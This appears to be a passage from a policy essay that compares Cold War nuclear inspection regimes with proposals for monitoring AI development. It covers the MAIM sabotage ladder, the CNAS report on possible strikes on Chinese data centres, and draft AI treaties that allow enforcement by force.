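This evidence is limited because Americans wrote down most of these conversations, and the 1963 message, though confidential, was part of a negotiation. Records of what Soviet leaders told one another in those years are scarce, whereas recordings exist of Saddam Hussein's meetings. But Khrushchev very probably meant his complaint, because he made it in public, in private and in retirement, and it was consistent with the size of his arsenal.

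The fear of spying was also partly correct, though the fear of attack was not borne out. Burr and Montford found that American thinking about inspection was strongly influenced by the hope of opening Soviet society to what Eisenhower called "qualified observers". In 1951 the CIA studied which side would learn more from mutual inspection of armed forces. It expected the United States to gain more collateral information because the Soviet Union was so closed, but thought Soviet inspectors would learn a great deal about atomic research. According to Coe and Vaynman, Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad.

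### What had changed by 1987

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of land-based missiles and put Soviet and American inspectors on each other's territory. The sensor that screened missiles leaving a Soviet factory helped make these inspections acceptable, but several things besides the inspection method had changed since 1963.

One reason for accepting inspections was that neither government could verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles without them. Satellites had been enough to verify the 1972 limits, but these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night.

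The Soviet arsenal had also grown enormously. Perkovich's *No Losers* puts the stockpiles from which the two countries later made their cuts at about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads. The Soviet Union now had missiles on submarines and mobile launchers as well as in silos, so an inspector who learned where some of them were could not help anyone destroy them all. The treaty also covered only intermediate-range weapons. Both sides kept the long-range forces on which their safety depended, and opened them to inspection only after trying the procedures on less important missiles (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

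The importance of survivable forces is an inference from the numbers, but the Soviet debates on record were more about embarrassment. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, which Coe and Vaynman describe from later accounts, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, opposed inspections of troops in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions. Oleg Grinevsky, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, replied that the Soviet Union would learn useful things about American forces in return. The political leaders outvoted Akhromeev and sent him to discuss inspections with the Americans.

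Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that the old resistance to inspections had basically been an effort to hide "weaknesses and inadequacies". He meant failings that threatened the careers of Soviet officials more than the country's defence. Inspections would give Gorbachev a better view of his own military industry. He also had a strong reason to want savings, because the armed forces consumed 15 to 17 percent of Soviet output, according to estimates by independent scholars in the late 1980s.

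As a deal came closer, American officials turned against their own government's original demand for inspections at any time and place. Some of them nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even Kellogg's cereal plant to Soviet inspectors. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, offered to let inspectors inside missile factories where the Americans had asked only to stand at the gate. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs, but a senior adviser's internal papers show that Moscow was seriously considering inspections. Less than a month before the treaty was finished, the main dispute was about which American sites to exclude from inspection.

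### The rules that made access tolerable

The INF Treaty gave both sides the same inspection rights. Inspectors first checked each country's declared holdings, then watched the missiles being destroyed, and then confirmed that the emptied sites had stopped work. They could make short-notice visits to listed sites, up to 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side could also station inspectors permanently at the gate of one factory.

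The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, extended inspection to long-range weapons. New START replaced it in 2011. The new treaty's limits were 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). It allowed each country 18 inspections a year. It also required the two countries to exchange data twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* They had carried out 328 inspections between them when inspections stopped in 2020, close to the most the treaty allowed.

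These treaties listed the sites inspectors could visit and set quotas on the visits, so the host could keep unrelated secrets elsewhere. But the lists revealed where each country based its nuclear weapons, the information Khrushchev had most wanted to protect. Each country also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and so accepted a kind of monitoring that Moscow had once called espionage.

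The treaties also specified the equipment. Soviet officials later complained that the factory sensor was producing images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. The complaint shows that they were still suspicious, but the agreed standard turned a vague charge of spying into something the two sides could measure. Joint commissions handled such disputes. The New START commission had to meet at least twice a year, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

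Baker finds that verification under the INF Treaty, START and New START had no known major failures, and that it detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence, and corrected the violation after the United States complained. Russia later deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. American intelligence discovered it after the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Neither discovery led to sabotage or an air strike.

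### How the inspections ended

Washington and Moscow stopped inspections together in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. That August, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors. It complained of a lack of reciprocity, arguing that Western sanctions on flights and visas would keep its own inspectors from reaching the United States.

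In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and gave a different reason. Ukrainian drones had struck bases housing Russia's long-range bombers, and Putin said the West had helped with the attacks and now wanted to inspect the same kind of site. NTI's account also mentions his objections to American support for Ukraine and to "other hostile actions of the west".

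The fear was partly justified, because the attacks had happened. But inspectors had not visited a Russian base for almost three years, and specialists already knew where the bomber bases were. No public evidence connects treaty inspections to the choice of targets. Keeping inspectors out did not protect the aircraft. In June 2025 Ukraine hit bombers at several Russian bases with drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks.

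Russia also used the suspension to put pressure on Washington over the war. When the treaty expired, the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* blamed "destructive steps" by the United States for making full compliance counterproductive. Both motives fit Russia's decision to stop verification but promise to keep to the limits, a promise the United States also made.

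Without inspections, it became harder to tell whether Russia was complying with the treaty. The American compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. Fox News reported that by early 2026 President Donald Trump was calling the treaty "grossly violated", a much stronger charge than the report had made. Inspectors could not confirm or refute it.

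In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but his government never formally accepted it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than fifty years, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia could load extra warheads onto its existing missiles faster than the United States could, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

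American officials said they wanted a broader treaty. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called a pact with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL (2026) reported. American diplomats met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to Fakti's *US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026), although China had ruled out three-way negotiations. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Negotiations with Russia or China have still not begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

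### Reciprocity, survivable forces and war

Burr and Montford describe how, in the early 1960s, Kennedy's advisers discussed military action, possibly with Moscow, to stop China from getting the bomb. Kennedy told Harriman to raise joint action during the Moscow talks at which Khrushchev told his story about the cat. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints, and China tested a bomb in 1964. While it was discussing an attack on China, the United States was negotiating over inspections with the Soviet Union, which, unlike China, could strike back.

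This suggests that Soviet weapons did more than any inspection rule to prevent an attack. But the weapons alone did not make inspection acceptable, since the Soviet Union had been able to retaliate for decades before it admitted inspectors. It accepted inspections only when its government also wanted to save money and the agreement left its most important forces intact.

Reciprocity then made the terms reasonable. It restrained American demands and gave Gorbachev's advisers an answer to the generals' objections. It worked because revealing the same information was about equally dangerous to both sides.

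The war in Ukraine ended that balance. Ukraine was attacking Russian bomber bases while American ones faced no attacks, so equal inspection rights no longer carried equal risks. Russia's nuclear forces still deterred the United States from striking, but they did not stop Ukraine, a third country with American support. Perkovich argues that arms control and political relations strengthen each other, but after 2022 the decline of each weakened the other.

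Baker finds it somewhat encouraging for AI that the superpowers revealed even their nuclear bases, and suggests that states could accept disclosing where their data centres are. That seems right for peacetime rivals. But unlike missiles, which a government can spread across submarines and mobile launchers, a large data centre can't be moved and takes a year or more to replace. If US-supplied weapons were used to attack sites in mainland China during a war over Taiwan, Beijing could refuse American inspectors for the reason Putin gave in 2023.

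## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a strategy that puts spying and sabotage on one ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM is the best-known strategy for deterring rival AI projects. It assumes that great powers would attack each other's data centres, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other's nuclear sites, even after one caught the other breaking a treaty.

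Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They wrote as private citizens, so their paper is an example of what a government might read about its rivals' thinking rather than a record of any government's decisions.

### Why rivals would disable a bid for dominance

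Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could invent weapons faster than others could counter them. It might learn to find hidden submarines and stop incoming missiles, which would end its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Since rivals would fear for their survival in either case, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act early.

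*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a country that started a few months behind might never catch up.

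Sabotage would also be fairly easy, according to the paper. A frontier data centre is huge and above ground, and no current defence can protect it there from hypersonic missiles. Burying it could take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still interfere during the work.

A government that expects rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to start it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think the threat of sabotage could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations. They believe this standoff already exists by default but must be maintained. They argue that states should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable. States should also build large data centres far from cities and make clear how they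 would respond to a bid for dominance. In their view, the standoff should in time give way to verified cooperation.

The premise that superintelligence would bring dominance is uncertain. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that to dominate, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from its rivals' retaliation to a bearable level, which would mean meeting several demanding technical conditions. But they add that a government might attack because it believed in the danger, even if the danger was not real. Estimates of how likely such an attack is vary widely. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND paper by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

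The argument has only partial historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American discussions in the early 1960s of crippling China's nuclear programme, but no attack followed.

### The five rungs

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make the order of escalation clear in advance, so that rivals recognise a limited attack as limited. They offer this example ladder, ordered from mildest to most severe.

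| Rung | What a state would do | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gather information about a rival's AI developers and facilities | Monitoring without consent |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a trained model or secretly degrade a training run | Theft or sabotage |
| Overt sabotage | Disrupt data centres or their power supply through cyberattacks | Sabotage |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants | Military force |
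| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI | War, or the threat of it |

The paper says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and it draws a threshold between espionage and covert sabotage. But its caption describes the whole ladder as "maiming actions", meaning actions that disable an AI project. A government that finds foreign spies in its laboratories could reasonably conclude that a rival following this strategy had taken the first step.

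### How monitoring selects targets and spares others

Spying comes first on the ladder because a state has to learn about a project before it can disrupt it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe intelligence agencies quietly collecting details about a project and then, "knowing what to target", moving on to covert sabotage.

Inspection is also meant to protect the many data centres that only run AI services for the public. A rival state that cannot distinguish them from a dangerous project might attack them all, but inspectors could identify the harmless ones. The paper argues that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so that it need not rely on spies alone "to decide whether maiming is justified". The same inspections would therefore also help a rival decide which data centres to attack.

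Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually inspect sites. Software at the site would examine the code and commands and report only whether the site was creating a dangerous new model, so the rival wouldn't learn anything else. They call the idea speculative and expect it to help mainly in the far future, when developers may need less hardware and fewer large sites.

The paper also recommends "joint off-switches" that several states could use together to disable a project. Separately, it proposes chips that report their location and shut down if someone moves them to a forbidden country. The location feature is aimed at smugglers and terrorists, but a buyer's government might also fear this kind of remote control.

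### Whether a monitored state could tell the difference

A government that discovers a foreign intruder in an AI developer's network cannot tell whether the intruder came to measure progress or prepare sabotage, because the same access may serve both purposes. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that security services both spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake.

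Weak security also makes both spying and sabotage easier. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence (ASI) should oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity. Without it, rivals would have a better view of each other's projects and could carry out more effective cyberattacks, which would make physical attacks less likely.

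Inspection is easier to judge while it is under way. The host knows who is inspecting, negotiates what they may see, and can insist on equipment that reports only a verdict. MAIM is also meant to be mutual, so American data centres would have to admit Chinese inspectors too. The United States limited its demands in 1987 because of that kind of reciprocity. But the host cannot see how its rival will use the verdict.

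The host knows that refusing inspections would be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its project and rejects demands for transparency, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could justifiably consider further steps. But a state may harden a data centre because it expects an attack, and rivals can misread a refusal, as they did when Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces.

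If spying is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, the rival already knows which sites to target, and inspectors can mainly help the host by showing which sites are harmless. But the host has to decide whether to admit inspectors without knowing how much the rival's spies have found.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state refuses inspections when they would make it too easy to attack. Under MAIM, states would deliberately remain easy to attack. A government that accepted this would have little more to fear from inspectors, but one that rejected it would see them as part of the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over member countries' territory. But Khrushchev had dismissed Eisenhower's original plan as a gift to the intelligence services, and countries signed the treaty only after the Cold War.

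A state whose rival followed MAIM would therefore be right to connect inspections with possible force, because the strategy connects them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme to argue that sabotage can work without the threat of retaliation. They published the comparison in September 2025, three months after the United States bombed enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors had recently visited. A Chinese official could read it as a warning that inspected sites can be attacked.

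### Rivals may misjudge each other's progress

MAIM requires each state to recognise a dangerous project in time to stop it, without acting so early that it attacks a harmless one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can do this. He imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. American analysts notice the stockpile and wrongly conclude that China is about to pull ahead, so Washington begins sabotage. The opposite mistake would be to miss a new design that lets China reach superintelligence first.

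Arnold thinks chips and data centres are incomplete evidence because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses the same example and compares it to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which also showed that states can misjudge a rival's technology.

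AI development is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it. A government that fears finding out too late has a reason to attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and may attack first. The result is an acute security dilemma, in which each side's fear makes the other's more reasonable. Spying worsens the dilemma because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the spying state build superintelligence.

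Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not their strategy. They argue that states would fear surprise whether or not anyone had written about MAIM, and that inspections and agreed warnings would at least reduce the confusion. This is a good defence of MAIM as a description of how rivals might behave, but a weaker one of MAIM as advice, because a state that has prepared sabotage and announced its readiness to use it can act more quickly on a false alarm.

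### Unclear red lines make a clean report less useful

A threat can deter only if its target has some idea what would trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing a red line at fully autonomous AI research, but developers are likely to automate their work gradually. Delaney points out that a state could also expand its computing capacity and training runs in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

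David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. They add that inspections would let states draw their lines earlier, with a wider safety margin.

They also deny that red lines need to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though the nuclear threat may not be the reason. Delaney gives a similar example involving Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

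Ambiguity may help deterrence, but it makes verification much less useful to the monitored state. An inspector may be able to confirm that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations but cannot confirm that the state has done nothing its rival will consider alarming. Even after a clean report, then, the state would not know it was safe. Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks to clarify the limits. If talks fail, they say, a rival can use early sabotage to signal that a state has crossed a line. The monitored state might then learn where the line is only when it is attacked.

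Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could also lower the risk of war by convincing its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They say such a promise is hard to believe because a penalty that matters today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made overwhelmingly strong, and because an aggressive government may replace a peaceful one. The same doubts apply to a promise never to use inspection data for an attack. But Patell and Guest note that rivals are also unsure whether dominance is possible and whether the United States would abuse it, so even partial reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking.

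### Why mild sabotage may not deter, and severe sabotage may not stay limited

In nuclear deterrence, an attacker expects retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a condition for when a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attempt. V* is the smallest prize that would make the attempt worthwhile. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. A prize worth about 12 is enough if the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, but the prize must be worth 910 if the chance is only 10 percent. The paper argues that a race to AI as capable as humans lacks the safeguard of retaliation, because the winner would dominate the loser too completely for the loser to strike back.

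Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would act before anyone won. But Abecassis and a group of RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman have both pointed out that this creates another weakness. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project costs 1 and success would be worth 20. If the state loses only its project when sabotage succeeds, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 95 percent chance of succeeding. If every state whose project fails also suffers a punishment worth 20, a chance of about 48 percent is enough to make the attempt no longer worthwhile. Rivals that cannot be almost certain of stopping a project therefore have a reason to threaten something worse than stopping it, which leads them toward the top of the ladder.

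Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent every attempt. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it may choose less dangerous methods. Mild sabotage also gives both sides time to negotiate before either does anything worse.

The ladder works only if the target recognises a mild attack as mild. Delaney notes that AI data centres are closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on one may seem more serious than the attacker intended. He also writes that China's long-range missiles apparently cannot carry out a strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. Kluth, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks the AI race is less like stable deterrence than a game of chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth borrows the nuclear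 strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, where either could accidentally start a fire that neither wants.

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". But Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is self-defence and the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. Even if they are right about who is to blame, threatening sabotage to make a state abandon a project is still coercion.

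### Delaney's estimate of about 25 percent

Delaney was an early sceptic. He and Peter Wildeford wrote *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* in April 2025 (cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In his later review, which considers Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, he divides the argument into three steps. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is deciding whether to stop it, but says the same logic would apply if the roles were reversed.

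| Step | Delaney's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to remove its government or end its status as a great power | 70% | 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | about 25% |

He gives reasons on both sides of each step. China will watch American AI closely, but its leaders may not take talk of total dominance seriously. They will not trust American promises, but they will fear retaliation and may hope to catch up by stealing models. The American public would probably prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, but American leaders may think China is bluffing or refuse to look weak.

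The final figure is the chance that MAIM would work roughly as proposed, slowing AI development by at least six months, not the chance of an attack. Delaney estimates that China would carry out seriously damaging attacks in 42 percent of cases, and that in about 17 percent the United States would not back down afterwards. His estimates therefore make forcible intervention more likely than successful deterrence.

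These three estimates are one researcher's judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives a combined probability of 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39 percent. The steps also affect one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate forcefully.

Readers of Delaney's original post disagreed with its estimates in both directions. One was 90 percent confident that China would be worried enough to sabotage American projects, and thought low-level sabotage very likely but direct strikes unlikely. This reader put the chance of a working standoff at about 60 percent with mild sabotage and 17 percent with extreme measures, although the numbers given for the extreme case multiply to about 13 percent. Another reader thought the 70 percent in the first step was far too high, arguing that Chinese technology executives would keep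 assuring the leadership that they were close behind, and that the leadership would not start a war over a danger that seemed so outlandish.

Delaney also thinks verification would be crucial to whether such a standoff could last. Without it, each side would fear that the other might secretly start a project, and would want to start its own first. The strategy therefore needs monitoring most during the standoff, when mutual threats of sabotage have made it hardest to accept.

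### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, applied similar reasoning to China in a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report considers what would happen if the United States or China neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks.

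CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends better tracking of what goes into AGI and of when AI systems pass important levels of performance, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. The same list includes diplomatic channels with China for discussing AGI.

The summary does not mention military strikes, but the full report does, according to quotations in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes puts sabotage, by infiltration or cyberattack, before bombs and missiles, and writes that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls physical attacks the "final option" and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. This order closely resembles the upper part of the MAIM ladder.

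Some accounts presented military strikes on data centres, an option that Stokes called the most dangerous, as his recommendation. TechRadar reported in its headline that he said the United States should bomb the data centres. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, also calls the strikes a proposal. His published recommendation is only to study intervention. But at an online event about a week after publication, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Monitoring would then inform the decision to attack, as it does in MAIM.

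CNAS also gives reasons to doubt that an attack would be needed. It argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. It adds that AGI may arrive gradually and without a clear sign, leaving officials no obvious moment to intervene. It also finds that China's AI community does not yet treat AGI as its main goal in the way Silicon Valley does.

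Chinese state media reacted angrily. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called the idea of strikes a "dangerous delusion" and warned that it could become official policy because CNAS has close ties to Washington. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if a state could label any other country's supercomputers or power grid a strategic threat. The commentary objects to force and to American efforts to contain Chinese technology, but not to the proposal to track China's progress. It is therefore evidence that Chinese commentators notice American talk of strikes, but not that they see monitoring as the first step toward them. It is also a newspaper commentary rather than a government statement.

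### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf, March 2026

By the time CNAS published its report, a state had attacked data centres in a war. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. TechRadar describes the weapons as missiles and says the attack knocked some American military capabilities offline. After the attack, Iran's Revolutionary Guards issued a target list naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

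Iran chose these targets without help from inspectors, so refusing inspections would not keep a state's large commercial data centres off an enemy's target list.

The attacks were retaliation in a war that had already begun, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a frontier training run. This makes them poor evidence that states will climb the MAIM ladder in peacetime. They do weaken one of Delaney's reasons for doubting that China would use force, that physical attacks on civilian AI projects lie far outside accepted behaviour. Delaney expected attacks on American AI infrastructure to seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

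Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, but the existing industry looks very different. Balents counts more than 300 data centres in three counties of northern Virginia, which carry an estimated 70 percent of the world's internet traffic and are a short drive from the Pentagon and the CIA's headquarters. An attack meant only to stop an AI project there could look to Washington like the start of a general war.

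## Draft AI agreements: monitoring with and without a right to use force

A treaty on AI could replace the threats of MAIM with agreed rules, but someone would still have to respond when a state broke them. Researchers first worked on how to detect violations. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues left open what the response should be and who should decide it. Later proposals range from military strikes on data centres to a loss of market access. They also differ in how far they block the three routes by which monitoring can lead to coercion, namely supplying targets, producing a finding that justifies action, and installing a means of control.

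### The MIRI draft: a ban run by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, is the most detailed draft. Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers offer the draft as an illustration, acknowledge that they are not experts in international law, and see no political will for it yet.

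The draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which would end frontier training runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that amount, and Grok 4 used about 500 times that amount. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

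Owners would have to keep a cluster in a declared facility if it was more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that size because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Each government would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and number of chips, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power sensors would monitor the sites continuously. If monitoring could not establish what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

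A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. An earlier version, *Article III*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave every member a say through a conference that would elect the council and consider reports of violations.

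### Force without a vote

A government that suspected a violation would first ask the other government to explain, and would get an answer within five days. It could then go to the council, which could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

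Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. But a member would not need the council's approval to use force. Article XII lets any single member take Protective Actions when it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is doing forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it must also come after milder steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The council would review each action, but the draft does not require it to do so beforehand.

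The draft's definitions presume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at building superintelligence, so the evidence would not have to show that anyone had that aim. On paper, a secret training run no larger than DeepSeek-V3's could justify forcible intervention, although the rule on proportionality would count against using force.

The MIRI draft makes an attack easier to authorise than an inspection. A challenge inspection would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year. Members could use force without a vote, however, so China could veto a challenge inspection of its own data centre but not a strike on it. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have taken the veto away from violators.

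Scher and colleagues tried to limit abuse. An attacker would have to publish a statement naming its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules. But if the attacker were the United States or China, the council could not rule against it without that country's own vote.

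One of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, shows why the review matters. They describe it as a campaign to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes after the country failed to comply with inspections. But most of the targets were not weapons sites, and many belonged to Saddam's government and security services. The bombing would probably have broken the draft's rule against using Protective Actions as a pretext for regime change.

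Countries could not avoid Article XII by leaving the treaty or staying out of it. A departing member would give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still be open to attack afterwards. Countries that had never joined would also be open to attack, and they would not have promised not to retaliate.

### How the MIRI draft treats the three routes

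The draft leaves all three routes open, the first deliberately. Scher and colleagues write that chips gathered at known sites are "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence", and they expect this to strengthen deterrence. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. Individual inspectors could not carry data out of a training site, and the draft allows less physical access to the most sensitive facilities, but these rules protect the contents of the computers better than the location of the building.

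Article XII is designed so that a finding could lead to sanctions or a strike. The draft also permits chips that the council could switch off remotely. The United States and China could each veto the use of this switch against themselves, but no other member could. Scher and colleagues mention but did not adopt a harsher option, in which either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters.

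In a version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. They accept this risk because they consider a race to superintelligence far more dangerous.

They also propose to reach the full treaty in stages. The first would include joint declarations and early research on verification. In the second, the United States and China would give each other confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. These steps involve no force, but a government that expected Article XII to follow might see even the early reports as a list of targets.

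### Consequences short of force

Daley examines a pact that would require notice of large training runs but not limit them. Monitors would follow each declared run. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that reveal tampering, and a jointly controlled secretariat would compare these with chip inventories. If the figures did not match, the secretariat could ask for managed access, a visit on which the host limits what inspectors see. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences. Daley's examples are closer inspection and suspending access to each other's markets.

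A state risks less by joining a pact like this, because a bad report would not give other states the right to attack it. They could still respond with economic denial, although both sides would lose trade. A truthful declaration could also alarm a rival even when nobody had broken a rule, as the IAEA's count of Iran's uranium probably did in 2025. A government that followed MAIM might treat the announcement of an enormous training run as a reason to sabotage it.

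Daley leaves partly open who decides. A jointly controlled secretariat could deadlock over ambiguous records, and he notes that no cryptographic method can settle whom both sides would trust to judge them. He is more definite about timing, and wants records that update during training and a fast procedure for challenging them, because a secretariat that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has copied the finished model is too late to warn anyone.

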